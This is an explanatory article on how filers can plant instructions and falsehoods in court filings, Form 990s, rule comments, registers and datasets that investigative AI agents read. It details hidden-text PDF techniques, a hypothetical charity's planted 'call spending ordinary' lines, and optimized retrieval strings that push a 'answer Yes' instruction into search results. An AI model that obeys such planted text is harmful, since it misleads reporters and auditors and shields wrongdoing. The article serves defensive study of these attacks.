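# Adversarial content planted in public records that investigative AI agents read

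## Investigative AI agents and the public records they read

An investigative agent is an AI system that searches, reads and compares records to find or test claims about an institution, for example that a charity pays its director's relatives or that a town hall overpays for medicine. Much of what it reads is public record, meaning documents and datasets that a public body receives or produces and opens to inspection. These include charities' tax returns, company accounts, tender notices, public comments on draft rules, and everything on a court docket, the official list of documents filed in a case. Reporters and auditors have always read such records by hand, and an agent lets them cover millions of pages.

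The weak point in public records is that the filer, the person or organisation that submits a document to a public body, is very often the one under investigation. A filer who expects an AI agent to read the document can include instructions that the agent will follow or a false statement that it will accept as true.

### From question to finding

An agent combines a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, with ordinary software that runs searches and opens files. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reserves the word "agent" for systems that keep track of earlier steps, make plans and act through outside tools. Some of the systems below are closer to fixed pipelines. The difference matters little for planted content, which can influence any system in which a model reads the filer's words.

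The best-documented example is an agent that The New York Times built to search the records on the financier Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department released on 30 January 2026. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) puts the release at roughly three million pages of PDFs, plus 1.1 million emails, 200,000 images and more than a thousand audio and video clips.

A reporter starts by typing a question in plain English, which may be just a name. The model turns it into database queries. One searches the released files for the name and its variants, another searches the Times's archive, and a third searches a feed of other outlets' headlines. The database returns the matching pages. This step, called retrieval, selects which documents or passages the model will read.

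Pages must exist as text before a query can find them. The Times used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn page images into text, and it had another model write captions for the photographs. Other agents extract the text after they download a file. The text then goes into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, along with the developers' standing instructions and the reporter's question. The model then writes a report with citations, and the reporter checks it against the cited originals.

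Retrieval errors are easy to overlook because they leave no trace in the answer. The Times wanted new material, so it built a matching method to flag pages that the government had released more than once. The sample query that Nguyen and colleagues print excludes the flagged pages. The team later checked 400 pairs of pages by hand and estimated that the method had caught 86 percent of the real duplicates, but that only 28 percent of the pages it flagged were duplicates. Many of the false matches only shared a form or a template. Queries of this kind therefore probably missed many pages that nobody had seen before, even though no one had tried to hide anything.

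### Who uses them, and on what

More than 100 Times journalists put about 4,500 questions to the Epstein agent between 9 February and mid-June, and its reports contributed to at least 20 published stories. The Times cautioned its reporters to distrust any statistic the agent offers, treat its reports as fallible, and verify every finding against the cited documents while adding reporting of their own. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Times has since folded the agent into a general newsroom tool. The Times has also used the same approach on some 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries.

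In *ALICE360*, Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues describe a pilot system at Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União. It processes purchasing documents from the national procurement portal, where Brazilian public bodies must publish what they buy. The system is designed to run nightly. It collects new files, applies OCR where necessary, and uses a language model to extract item descriptions from the PDFs. It then splits the text into chunks and stores them in an index that can be searched by meaning instead of exact wording. To judge a price, it finds similar past purchases, uses a model to check that they are comparable, and applies an ordinary statistical test. If it finds fewer than three comparable items, it returns "inconclusive". Otherwise, an auditor receives an assessment that lists the source items.

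The purchases within reach totaled about R$591 billion in the year to July 2024. Precision was 94.1 percent in a small pilot sample. The designers used the PDFs because the portal's data fields were too limited. This is a common problem, since the details an investigator wants are in free text, where filers have the most freedom over what they write.

Brazil's audit court runs ChatTCU, which TCU (2025) describes as a platform of AI agents that interact with one another and with internal systems. The country's Comptroller General has its own procurement checker, which applies 37 automated audit checks to data from several government portals, according to Borges, Belga and colleagues.

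The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is at an earlier stage. Its division that oversees charities plans to launch a large language model to help with referrals, according to the accounting firm EY's (2026) summary of the IRS's *Tax Exempt and Government Entities Fiscal Year 2026 Program Letter*. A referral is a tip or complaint that an organisation may be breaking the rules, so the model would read text written by accusers and perhaps by the charity. The division also wants AI tools that look for improper relationships and fraud.

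These are plans, and outsiders cannot easily follow what becomes of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 the agency reported in 2022. The IRS listed 61 percent of them as still in development. It could withhold more than half from public reporting because they were sensitive or research projects, so a charity can hardly know which of its filings a model reads.

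### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into material that a model will read, hoping that the model obeys it. The attack is indirect because the user or the agent's own search, rather than the attacker, brings the text to the model.

Well-built database programs prevent this sort of trick by sending commands and data separately. If someone's surname contains a database command, the database just stores it as a surname. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developers' instructions, the reporter's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the same computation over all of them to produce the next token. Special markers label the source of each part, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a document's. But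 training only makes a model tend to do this, and nothing in its design enforces it, so an attacker can keep looking for phrasings that make the model fail to do so.

Developers also can't have the model disregard what a document contains, because the document is supposed to change the answer. Deleting every command from the text wouldn't work either, because official records contain many legitimate ones. A judge may order a party to produce its accounts, and a tax form or footnote may direct the reader to a schedule or exhibit that a competent investigator would check.

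An attacker needs little access, as an experiment in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The attacker was a seller who could write only the content attached to its own product. It could not touch the agent, the user's private data or the public facts about the product. The assistant was GPT-5, a model from 2025, and six other set-ups, one of them also GPT-5, played the user. The seller's instructions raised the share of episodes in which the simulated user approved the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments. A shopping assistant is not an auditor, and no real users took part, so those figures are weak evidence of how a records agent would fare. But a filer has the same kind of access as the seller, because filers write the content about themselves.

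A hypothetical charity illustrates the two kinds of planting. Suppose the Marrow Bay Relief Fund paid $400,000 last year to a catering firm owned by its director's brother. Like many American charities, it files a Form 990, an annual return that the IRS makes public.

Suppose first that the fund reports the payment and every other figure on the form correctly, but adds a few lines to the free-text pages at the back. These lines tell any AI system that reads the form to call the fund's spending ordinary and to leave suppliers out of its summary. They are a planted instruction, which is text that someone places in a record to direct any AI system that reads it.

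Now suppose that the fund leaves those lines out and instead falsely answers "no" where the form asks about business with relatives of its officers. This answer would fool a tired accountant as easily as a model. It is a planted falsehood, a false statement or data entry that someone places in a record so that human or machine readers will believe it.

The defences against planted instructions and false answers have little in common. Software or a careful person can find the planted instructions in the file itself, without knowing anything about caterers. The false "no" looks just like a true one, so a model that never obeyed a planted instruction would still repeat it. Only outside evidence exposes it, such as the brother's name in the company register.

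The Times's rule of checking citations against originals also catches some errors and misses others. A reporter who opens the cited page will notice if the agent misdescribed it. But the false "no" will be on the page, as the agent reported, and she may count it as confirmed. And if planted lines led the agent to leave out the payment, she will have no citation to check.

Some filers may not need either method. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their disclosures so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try this as a class exercise. They may not rewrite a company's annual report, but they may reorder its paragraphs, since some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Bloomberg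 Government names no company that has done this, so it is unclear how common the practice is. It would be hard to punish, since every sentence can be true and none is addressed to an AI model.

### How public records differ from web pages

Attackers can plant text on any web page, so any agent that browses the web faces this problem. The problem is harder in several ways when the agent reads public records.

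An investigator who distrusts a company's website can consult its customers, its rivals and the press, but the only detailed account of a small charity's finances may be the return that the charity wrote. Historians face the same difficulty with company papers made public through litigation. Akselrad and Proctor (2026) call such collections "adversarial archives" in *INDRA*, which describes an AI tool for searching them. They explain that companies gave up the papers under duress or by court order, so a reader cannot always take them at face value. They add that some memos were written with a future lawsuit in mind.

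The receiving office usually has to accept what people file, whereas a search engine can drop a spam page. A court clerk or a tax office mostly checks whether a document is complete and on time. Any check of whether it is true comes later, if at all. The IRS oversees about 1.9 million exempt organisations, and TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, found that the IRS completed 15 percent fewer examinations of them in fiscal year 2025 than in 2021. The division has lost 723 employees, about a third of its staff, in departures that began in 2025.

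Records also last, so agents in 2031 will still be able to read a return filed in 2026. A correction is often added beside the old version without replacing it. A planted instruction can therefore reach new agents for years, but the person who planted it can't reword it once newer models stop following it, and the evidence stays on file under the filer's name.

A filing on a government website may carry a stamp and a case number, but these prove only that an office received it. People often mistake receipt for endorsement, and an agent that ranks sources by the website that hosts them would make the same mistake. The Justice Department published the Epstein files, for example, but many of the leads that Times reporters drew from them concerned unproven allegations against living people, and most leads did not hold up when checked.

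### Three readers of one filing

Readers who use AI tools on court filings have different powers and different things to lose, but discussions of "AI reading court filings" tend to group them together. All of them may run the same document through their tools.

The body that decides on a filing may run its own AI tool, as the IRS plans to do with referrals. Someone who plants text for that tool wants a favourable decision, such as a closed complaint or an approved application. They take a considerable risk, because the body holds the original file and can demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

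An opposing party's tool is one used by the other side in a dispute, typically a law firm that runs its opponent's documents through AI. Someone who plants content for this tool to read wants to leave the opponent less prepared. Much of this material passes directly between the parties and never becomes a public record. The targeted party has lawyers with a strong incentive to look closely, and it can complain to a judge. Most documented attempts to plant instructions in official papers come from litigation and target tools that courts or opposing lawyers might use, so they are weak evidence about how often anyone targets an auditor.

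An outside investigator's agent works for a reporter, a watchdog group, an academic or an investor. The filer wants it to produce no story and no alert. The investigator usually has only the public copy and no power to compel answers, and the filer may never learn who read the document. But the investigator can check the filing against anything else on the public record. The Brazilian audit court's system belongs mostly with this group because public bodies post purchasing documents to buy things, and the court's software reads them without being asked to. The court does, however, have legal powers that a newspaper lacks.

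Findings about one of these readers apply only partly to another. An experiment showing that a planted line can flip a yes-or-no ruling on a single document applies directly to the deciding body's tool. It applies less directly to an investigator's agent, which may read the same line among hundreds of other pages while answering a question that the filer had to guess years earlier.

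## Who can put text into an official record, and what is checked

Some of the records that investigative agents read let a person add text in five minutes without giving a name, while others require a registered organisation and the signature of someone who can go to prison for lying.

The table compares five channels under US federal practice. The column on registers also covers Companies House, the UK's company registrar. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives the reports of companies listed in the US.

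| | Court e-filing | Charity tax returns (Form 990) | Comments on proposed rules | Company and securities registers | Open government datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Parties and their lawyers; outsiders with the judge's permission | Tax-exempt organisations | Anyone | Companies, their officers and agents; some investors | Public bodies, which often pass on what others sent them |
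| Identity check | Court account for lawyers; signature and contact details on each paper | Tax number and an officer's signature | A test that the user is human; anonymous option | UK: proof of identity for new directors. SEC: filing credentials | Staff log-in; for the original source, anything from strict to none |
| Free text and attachments | Legal argument and exhibits | Programme descriptions and supplementary pages; few attachments | 5,000 characters, plus files of up to 10 MB each | Company names, notes to accounts, narrative reports, exhibits | Any descriptive column; linked files |
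| Check before publication | Almost none | Automated checks of format and completeness | Agency screening for spam, profanity, private data | Format and completeness; Companies House can query and reject | The publisher's own, which vary |
| Spread of copies | Minutes | Months, then bulk files | Often days, then bulk files | SEC: minutes. UK: after processing, then data feeds | On the publisher's schedule |
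| Withdrawal | By court order | Amended return; the original remains | Agency may withdraw it | Amendment; the UK registrar can also remove material | Publisher may replace or delete it |
| Penalty for falsehood | Judge's sanctions; perjury if sworn | Up to three years in prison | Up to five years in prison | UK: up to two years. SEC: up to 20 for executives who certify a false report | Depends on the law behind the original submission |
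| Cost to the planter | About $400 to open a civil case | Control of a charity's return | Nothing | A small fee (UK); a reporting company's costs (SEC) | Varies |
| Traceability | High | High | Low | High at the SEC, improving in the UK | Often lost |
| Reach | Anyone researching the parties | Anyone researching the charity | Wide availability, small chance of selection | Wide, through data feeds | Wide but hard to aim |

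### Comments on proposed rules

US agencies must let the public comment on most draft rules, and most agencies collect the comments through Regulations.gov, a site run by the General Services Administration (GSA). According to the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, the site's form requires a first and last name from individuals and a name and type from organisations, but only the comment itself from people who choose to comment anonymously. Everyone must also pass reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from software.

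Even when a comment carries a name, the name is weak evidence of who submitted it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) examined ten agencies that receive many comments and found that all of them accepted "Anonymous Anonymous", a single letter in each required field, or an invented address. Rulemaking law does not require agencies to verify identity, and none of the comment sites could do so. The form has since changed, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still does not verify submitters' details, according to its *How We Handle Your Comments*. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require agencies to check, as far as they can, that a human submitted each electronic comment, but not to verify that person's identity.

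The comment box holds 5,000 characters, but attachments can hold far more. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists more than 20 accepted file types, including PDFs, spreadsheets and web pages. OSHA limits each file to 10 megabytes.

Staff review comments before the public sees them. GSA says that comments sent through its programming interface appear only after an agency approves them. The EPA rejects threats and profanity, and it keeps copyrighted material offline unless the commenter proves a right to share it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Commenter's Checklist* includes spam, duplicates, personal data and comments unrelated to the rule among its reasons for not posting a comment. Neither list mentions text addressed to an AI system, although an official who noticed some could reasonably call it spam.

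Agencies have reasons not to enforce truthfulness in what people submit. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission decided to keep exempting rulemaking comments from its rule against written misrepresentations. According to GAO, it feared that disputes over truthfulness would discourage people from taking part.

Most of the technical barriers deal with volume. Revesz, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, described a deduplication tool that helped one agency reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. In August 2025 GSA closed the interface that advocacy groups had used to submit comments in bulk, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Common Dreams quotes GSA's notice, which allowed only approved exceptions. These measures may slow a mass campaign, but they do almost nothing to stop a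 planted instruction, which needs only one comment that a person can submit by hand. Writing that comment also takes very little effort. By July 2026 the tax authorities were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them AI-generated, according to Cohn's *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (2026).

Until 4 September 2026, the Regulations.gov comment form let anyone who attached a file declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the docket's public comment count without checking it. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tried this on a land-management docket and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. GSA has removed the question from the form but has not corrected the old totals.

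The Fish and Wildlife Service posts comments within 24 to 48 hours, depending on volume. Anyone can then download a whole docket as a spreadsheet file, as GSA announced in *Bulk data download is here on Regulations.gov* (2022). GSA never releases commenters' email addresses, street addresses or phone numbers, and each agency decides whether to release names. An outside investigator's agent may therefore see a comment with no author, even if the commenter gave the agency a name and an email address.

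Neither the public nor agency staff can edit a comment once it is on the site, but an agency can take it down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reserves the right to withdraw certain comments, according to its *Commenting on notices*. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, urges agencies to let people request the removal of comments that misuse their names, and to note the removal in the docket. GSA's data marks withdrawn comments and gives the reason. An agent that searches a copy downloaded before the withdrawal will still find the comment's text, but not the mark.

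This makes comments the easiest channel to use and the hardest to trace, but planted text is more likely to reach some AI tools than others. The EPA may use AI to sort and summarise comments, so a planted line has a fair chance of reaching the agency's own tool. It is less likely to reach an outside investigator's agent, because the agent's retrieval step would have to pick that comment out of the whole docket. The White House budget office's 2026 docket on grant rules, for example, holds 164,654 posted comments.

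### Court filings and charity returns

Anyone can open a federal civil case for about $400, and a judge can waive the fee for someone who cannot afford it. Lawyers file through accounts that require admission to the court, while many people without lawyers file on paper. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require every filing to include a signature and the signer's address, email address and phone number.

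The same rules forbid clerks to refuse a document only because its form is wrong, so clerks filter out little. A document that a lawyer files electronically usually appears within minutes on PACER, the federal courts' paid website. Volunteers who buy documents there can add copies to CourtListener, a free archive. A judge can later seal or strike a filing, but the docket entry usually remains, and so do any copies that people have already saved.

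The general federal law against false statements exempts what a party or its lawyer submits to a judge in a case. That leaves perjury law, which covers sworn statements, and the judge's power to impose sanctions. Filings are signed, so a planted line is easy to trace to one side, and the opponent has a strong reason to look for it. An investigator researching the party is likely to read the planted line, because complaints and exhibits often contain details that appear nowhere else.

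Charities can put text into the public record through the Form 990, an exception to the US law that keeps most tax returns confidential. They must file it electronically, and the IRS's software rejects returns with missing schedules or badly formed entries. The software does not compare the answers with the charity's books.

On Form 990, a charity describes its mission and main programmes in prose. It can add explanations on Schedule O, the supplementary pages where the hypothetical Marrow Bay Relief Fund put its lines for AI readers. An outsider cannot add anything without help from the charity or its accountant, so planted text almost always comes from the charity or someone working for it.

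These returns become public slowly. A charity whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can get an automatic extension to November. The IRS then releases electronic returns in batches, and sites such as ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer republish them. An agent might first read the fund's 2025 return in early 2027. The fund can later file an amended return without the lines, but the original stays public.

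The delay hardly reduces the chance that an agent will read the planted text. An agent asked about a small charity will almost certainly open its Form 990, so the text does not have to stand out among 164,000 other documents.

### Company and securities registers

Companies House long accepted most filings on trust. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* gave it wider powers to question and reject them, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity. Companies House's *Our new powers in action tackling company cloning* (2025) describes how fraudsters had registered companies under the names of well-known restaurant groups and people in the hospitality trade. The registrar removed 2,895 fraudulent appointments and 965 companies, and changed the names of 929 of the associated companies. It acted after the entries had appeared on the register, so other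 people's software could already have copied them.

Knowingly filing false information with Companies House can bring up to two years in prison. The registrar can also impose financial penalties under a regime that Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Companies House toughens up on company names* calls a significant development.

A company needs credentials to file reports with the SEC, and its annual report includes many pages of narrative. The SEC's system checks the format and publishes most filings within minutes. Staff review comes later and may not happen every year, because the law requires them to review each listed company's disclosures only at least once every three years. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify annual and quarterly reports, and shareholders can sue over false ones. Planting text in these filings is hard for an outsider, but the company itself can put it in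 a report it already has to file. Investors' software reads the report as soon as it is published.

### Company names written as computer code

Registers have carried text aimed at machines before. In December 2016 Sam Pizzey registered a British company whose name looked like a command to delete a database table. The name was a joke borrowed from a webcomic in which a boy's name deletes his school's records, and Pizzey deliberately got the code wrong. The company dissolved on 17 November 2020, according to its Companies House entry, though The Stack's *British gov't aims to kill off Companies House's Bobby Tables problem* described it in 2022 as still registered. Companies House now withholds the name.

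Another company's name, registered on 16 October 2020, contained working code. If a website copied the name into a page without neutralising it, the visitor's browser would fetch and run a script from another site. Criminals use this technique, called cross-site scripting, to steal log-ins. This script only raised a harmless alert. The founder said he had expected no problem. When he found one, he told Companies House and the National Cyber Security Centre and agreed to change the name.

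*THAT COMPANY WHOSE NAME USED TO CONTAIN HTML SCRIPT TAGS LTD* changed its name on 27 October, eleven days after incorporation, according to its Companies House entry. Companies House hid the old name, and The Stack reports that it also removed the name from scanned PDFs.

Within eleven days, the code had run on other people's websites. The founder wrote on a developers' forum that he was contacting every site that had triggered his script, where he could find a contact. The registrar had published the name accurately, as the rules then required. The weakness was in the sites that reused its data, and an investigative agent that reads the register is in the same position.

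Parliament responded by banning companies from registering a name that, in the Secretary of State's opinion, "consists of or includes computer code". Under Section 76C of the Companies Act, in the part headed *A company's name* (2023), the registrar can also rename an existing company whose name contains code and delete references to the old name. Both provisions have applied in full since 4 March 2024, and Better Regulation's *Registrar's power to change names containing computer code* gives that date for the renaming power.

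Neither founder was targeting an investigator or an AI model, so these cases show only that such text can enter a register and spread. The remedies also have limited use against planted instructions. A website can reliably turn code into harmless characters, but a language model has no equivalent step. A plain-English instruction for an AI system to overlook something is also not computer code in the ordinary sense, although an official might stretch the term to cover it. Pizzey saw the difficulty in 2022, when he suggested "how normal can I make a malicious company name look?" as a next project.

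### Open government datasets

Public bodies supply the datasets listed on Data.gov, the catalogue of US government datasets, so members of the public cannot simply upload a file there. But many of those bodies compile their datasets from what other people send them. For instance, anyone can submit a report to the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, with a warning that knowingly filing a false one is a crime. Open datasets also include spreadsheets of comments from Regulations.gov and lists of companies with the names they chose themselves.

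Provenance, the recorded origin and history of a document, tends to get lost before an agent reads the document. An entry that an unknown person submitted through a web form may reach the agent with a government department as its only named source. Some publishers record who submitted each entry, but others never collected that information. A publisher can also replace a faulty file without announcing it, so new readers get the corrected version but people with older copies aren't told about the change.

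Pizzey told The Stack that he would expect trouble sooner in less closely watched collections, such as those on data.gov.uk, the British government's open data site, than in the company register. This was a guess, and he cited no case. His guess about weak checks is reasonable, but someone who plants text in one row of a large dataset has little control over which agent reads it, or whether any does.

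### Why perjury frightens a charity more than an anonymous commenter

An officer who wilfully signs a materially false Form 990 under penalty of perjury faces up to three years in prison, while a commenter who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five. The Regulations.gov terms, which ToS;DR's *User Notice* reproduces, warn of the law on false statements and of another against using someone else's identity.

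But a prosecutor has to find the commenter first. In 2019, GAO found that Regulations.gov kept web logs for security and maintenance, but nobody had ever linked them to particular comments. The Federal Communications Commission did not store commenters' IP addresses with their comments either. Investigators might still trace someone in a serious case, but a single odd comment rarely gives them a reason to try.

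A charity's tax return identifies who filed it. If Marrow Bay's treasurer signs the return with the false "no" about business with relatives, it carries the fund's tax number and her name, and by signing she declares that she has examined it and believes it to be true. She cannot say later that someone else was speaking for the fund. She can say that she made an honest mistake, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise, but an email about her director's brother might be enough. The fund could also lose donors, grants or its tax exemption without any criminal trial. The commenter has no such stake and can leave the site and never return.

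The threat of punishment depends on someone checking, and the IRS now completes fewer examinations than it did in 2021. The threat is also weaker for a director who is already stealing from the charity. He already risks prison, and an honest "yes" on the form might get him caught, so a false answer may look safer to him.

Perjury law is also poorly suited to planted instructions. It punishes statements that the signer does not believe, and a line telling an AI system to leave suppliers out of its summary is neither true nor false. A prosecutor could try the part of the false-statement law that covers hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme, but that would be hard to argue if the same return reports the payment to the caterer in full. A charity that plants an instruction but reports accurate figures probably risks less from the courts than from a reporter who finds the instruction in its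 return.

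## How text in a filed document reaches the model

Planted text can affect an agent's findings only after software extracts it from the filed document and the agent selects it to read.

Suppose a former employee sues the Marrow Bay Relief Fund, and the fund files a PDF of its catering contracts as an exhibit. A volunteer copies the PDF from PACER to CourtListener, which the nonprofit Free Law Project runs. A program called Doctor then extracts the text, and CourtListener stores it in a field that other software can request, according to Free Law Project's *PACER Data APIs*. Since August 2026, legal teams have also been able to connect CourtListener to an AI assistant from Google Cloud (2026). An agent that requests only the text field gets the exhibit's words without seeing its pages.

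### The page and the text layer

A PDF consists largely of commands that draw characters from a given font at set positions on the page. A viewer carries out these commands to display the page. Extraction software skips the drawing and uses a lookup table to turn each character code into a letter, which gives it the text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in the file. Because the lookup table is separate from the shapes in the font, a PDF can display an "R" that software extracts as an "A".

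*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the format deliberately separates the displayed page from the extracted text, because this helps with searching, copying and accessibility. The format is older than language models, and its standard does not require the two to match.

A scanned page has no text layer unless someone adds one. In 2016 CourtListener had about a million image-only PDFs, which its operators used OCR to make searchable, according to Free Law Project's *Extracting Text from Our Collection of PACER Documents* (2016). OCR works from the image of the page, so it mostly misses text that people can't see. But it is slow, and when Liu and Ming ran it on academic PDFs, each one took more than 20 seconds on average. At that rate, a million PDFs would take one machine about 230 days.

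Many systems therefore try the text layer first. Free Law Project says Doctor does this and uses OCR only when it has to. According to Inrupt's *OCR Service*, the manual for a document-search product, the software by default runs OCR only on pages whose text layer has fewer than 50 characters. This works well for documents that aren't meant to deceive, but if the fund's exhibit were a scan with a paragraph of invisible text on top, the software would extract that paragraph and ignore the contract in the picture. Invisible text alone wouldn't be suspicious, since Doctor can add transparent text to scans so that people can copy the words.

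Some AI services give the model both a PDF's extracted text and images of its pages. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes this arrangement for models with vision, and Anthropic describes it for its Claude models. In principle, the model could notice that a sentence in the extracted text is missing from the image.

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from what the page shows. They used them to put false statements into one-page documents, then asked seven commercial AI services, as they stood in March 2026, to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. They counted a technique as working if the service repeated the false content at least once in ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 techniques worked on each service, and most of those worked at least eight times in ten. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 21 techniques worked, and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 did,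 even though both companies supply page images to the model. In 1,260 control runs without the techniques, no service produced the false content.

The test used planted falsehoods, so it shows that models accept false statements that people can't see, but it doesn't show whether they follow hidden instructions. A more capable model may not solve the problem. Three Claude models of different abilities fell for the same 15 techniques, probably because the same software prepared the PDFs for all of them.

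The strongest protection is to turn every page into an image and ignore the text layer, but it works only if the service does this every time. When Liu and Ming tested the 25 techniques in Google's Gemini web chat, none worked on one-page documents or on documents lengthened to 40 or 80 pages with harmless material, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched to reading the text layer, perhaps to save money, and didn't tell the user.

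### Where people and software see different things

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists common ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages. Liu and Ming tested most of the PDF methods on ten programs that can both display a page and extract its text. The table gives their counts and adds some hiding places they did not test.

| Where the text is | What a person sees | Programs that extracted it (of 10) | Innocent reason for it |
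|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white page | Blank space | 9 | Lettering meant for a dark background |
| Tiny text | Nothing, or a thin line | 10 | Fine print |
| Transparent text | Nothing | 10 | Searchable text over a scan |
| Under a shape or picture | The shape or picture | 9 | Failed redaction |
| Beyond the edge of the page | Nothing | 3 | Leftovers from page design |
| In a layer that is switched off | Nothing | 6 | Optional layers in plans and maps |
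| In an altered font lookup table | Different words | 7 | Faulty or unusual fonts |
| In replacement text for screen readers | Different words | 5 | Accessibility |
| In metadata, such as the title field | Nothing, unless they open the file's properties | Not tested | Title, author and date |
| In PDF notes or HTML comments | Often nothing | Not tested | Remarks by reviewers or programmers |
| In hidden parts of an HTML page | Nothing | Not tested | Menus that open with a click |
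| In free-text cells of XML or CSV data | Often only the start of a long cell | Not tested | Descriptions and explanations |

Court records have contained text hidden under shapes for years, usually by accident. Free Law Project's *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* explains that people often try to redact a document by drawing a black box over the words, but anyone can still copy the words underneath. SCOTXblog's *Redaction failures in PACER* describes a 2011 study by Tim Lee, who searched 1.8 million PACER documents and confirmed 194 failed redactions. These failures show that covered text can survive filing, publication and copying, although nobody planted those words for a machine to read.

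Different agents can get different text from the same file. Murray found that pdftotext, which Doctor uses, ignored text in a switched-off layer and text placed far outside the page, but ChatGPT received both. An investigator who reads CourtListener's extracted text might therefore miss a planted line that a colleague's chatbot picks up from the original PDF.

OCR can also pick up text that people would probably miss. Murray found that Tesseract, the OCR program that Doctor uses, could read almost-white text on a white page. OCR offers no protection against an instruction in ordinary black type on page 28 of an exhibit, where a person may never look.

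HTML matters mainly for company reports, because the SEC accepts them in that format. An HTML file can contain text that browsers don't display, and whether that text reaches a model depends on how the extraction software cleans the file. Doctor removes font tags, which can set the colour and size of text, but keeps the words inside them, so text that a font tag made white would come out looking like any other text. Doctor also keeps text that browsers normally show only when scripts are turned off.

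XML and CSV files have no visible page. The IRS releases electronic Form 990s as XML, and the free text on Schedule O is one field among hundreds. The Marrow Bay fund can't hide its lines there by making them white, so anyone who opens the return on a website can read them. The fund is betting that nobody reads the last pages. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, warn that instructions in a database can stay dormant until an AI system queries it.

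A filer can also mislead software without hiding any text. A PDF can store its text in a different order from the one shown on the page, so software may read down the columns of a table when a person would read across the rows. If the software pairs a $400,000 payment with the wrong supplier, the extracted text alone won't show the error. Many tables and two-column pages have the same problem even when the filer didn't intend to mislead anyone.

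### How similarity search ranks passages

A planted passage in a searchable collection has no effect on the agent unless the agent retrieves it. A keyword search finds passages that contain the user's words, while a similarity search finds passages with a related meaning. *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a search for "tenant evicted for having a dog", which can also find a case about a landlord who removed a renter for breaking a pet policy.

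To do this, an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. CourtListener's model produces 768 numbers for each passage of up to 512 tokens, according to Free Law Project's *Semantic Search* (2025). The same model converts the user's question, and the search compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

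Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for the passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their overall size. The score runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for closer matches. The search returns the passages with the highest scores, often only the top five or ten. To be returned, a planted passage therefore has to outscore almost everything else in the collection, but it doesn't have to be a good answer.

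CourtListener's similarity search covers only judges' opinions, so it would not return the fund's exhibit. But the Brazilian audit court's price-checking system indexes purchasing documents by meaning, and an investigator can build a similar index from any set of filings.

### Getting planted text into the top five

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether an attacker could get a planted document through this step. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. They picked 100 questions per collection and planted one document for each. The attack succeeded if that document was among the five the search returned. The attacker could not see the collection or the inner workings of the embedding model, but could send the model text and get the numbers back.

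The planted document contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to every question. On its own, the document never reached the top five results in any collection. Copying the user's question into it helped, but on the hardest collection this worked only about 20 percent of the time.

Chang and colleagues then put a short string of words in front of the instruction. A program chose the words by trying random strings, keeping those that made the document score as most similar to the question, and generating more like them. In seven of the 11 collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the document into the top five results almost every time. On harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Finding a string cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. On the one collection where the team tested all eight embedding models,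 the attack worked almost every time on all eight, including the larger and newer ones.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An investigation of a small charity is therefore more vulnerable, since few documents discuss its suppliers and a planted passage has little competition. A docket with thousands of comments on the same rule is harder to attack, because many of them will match any question about that rule.

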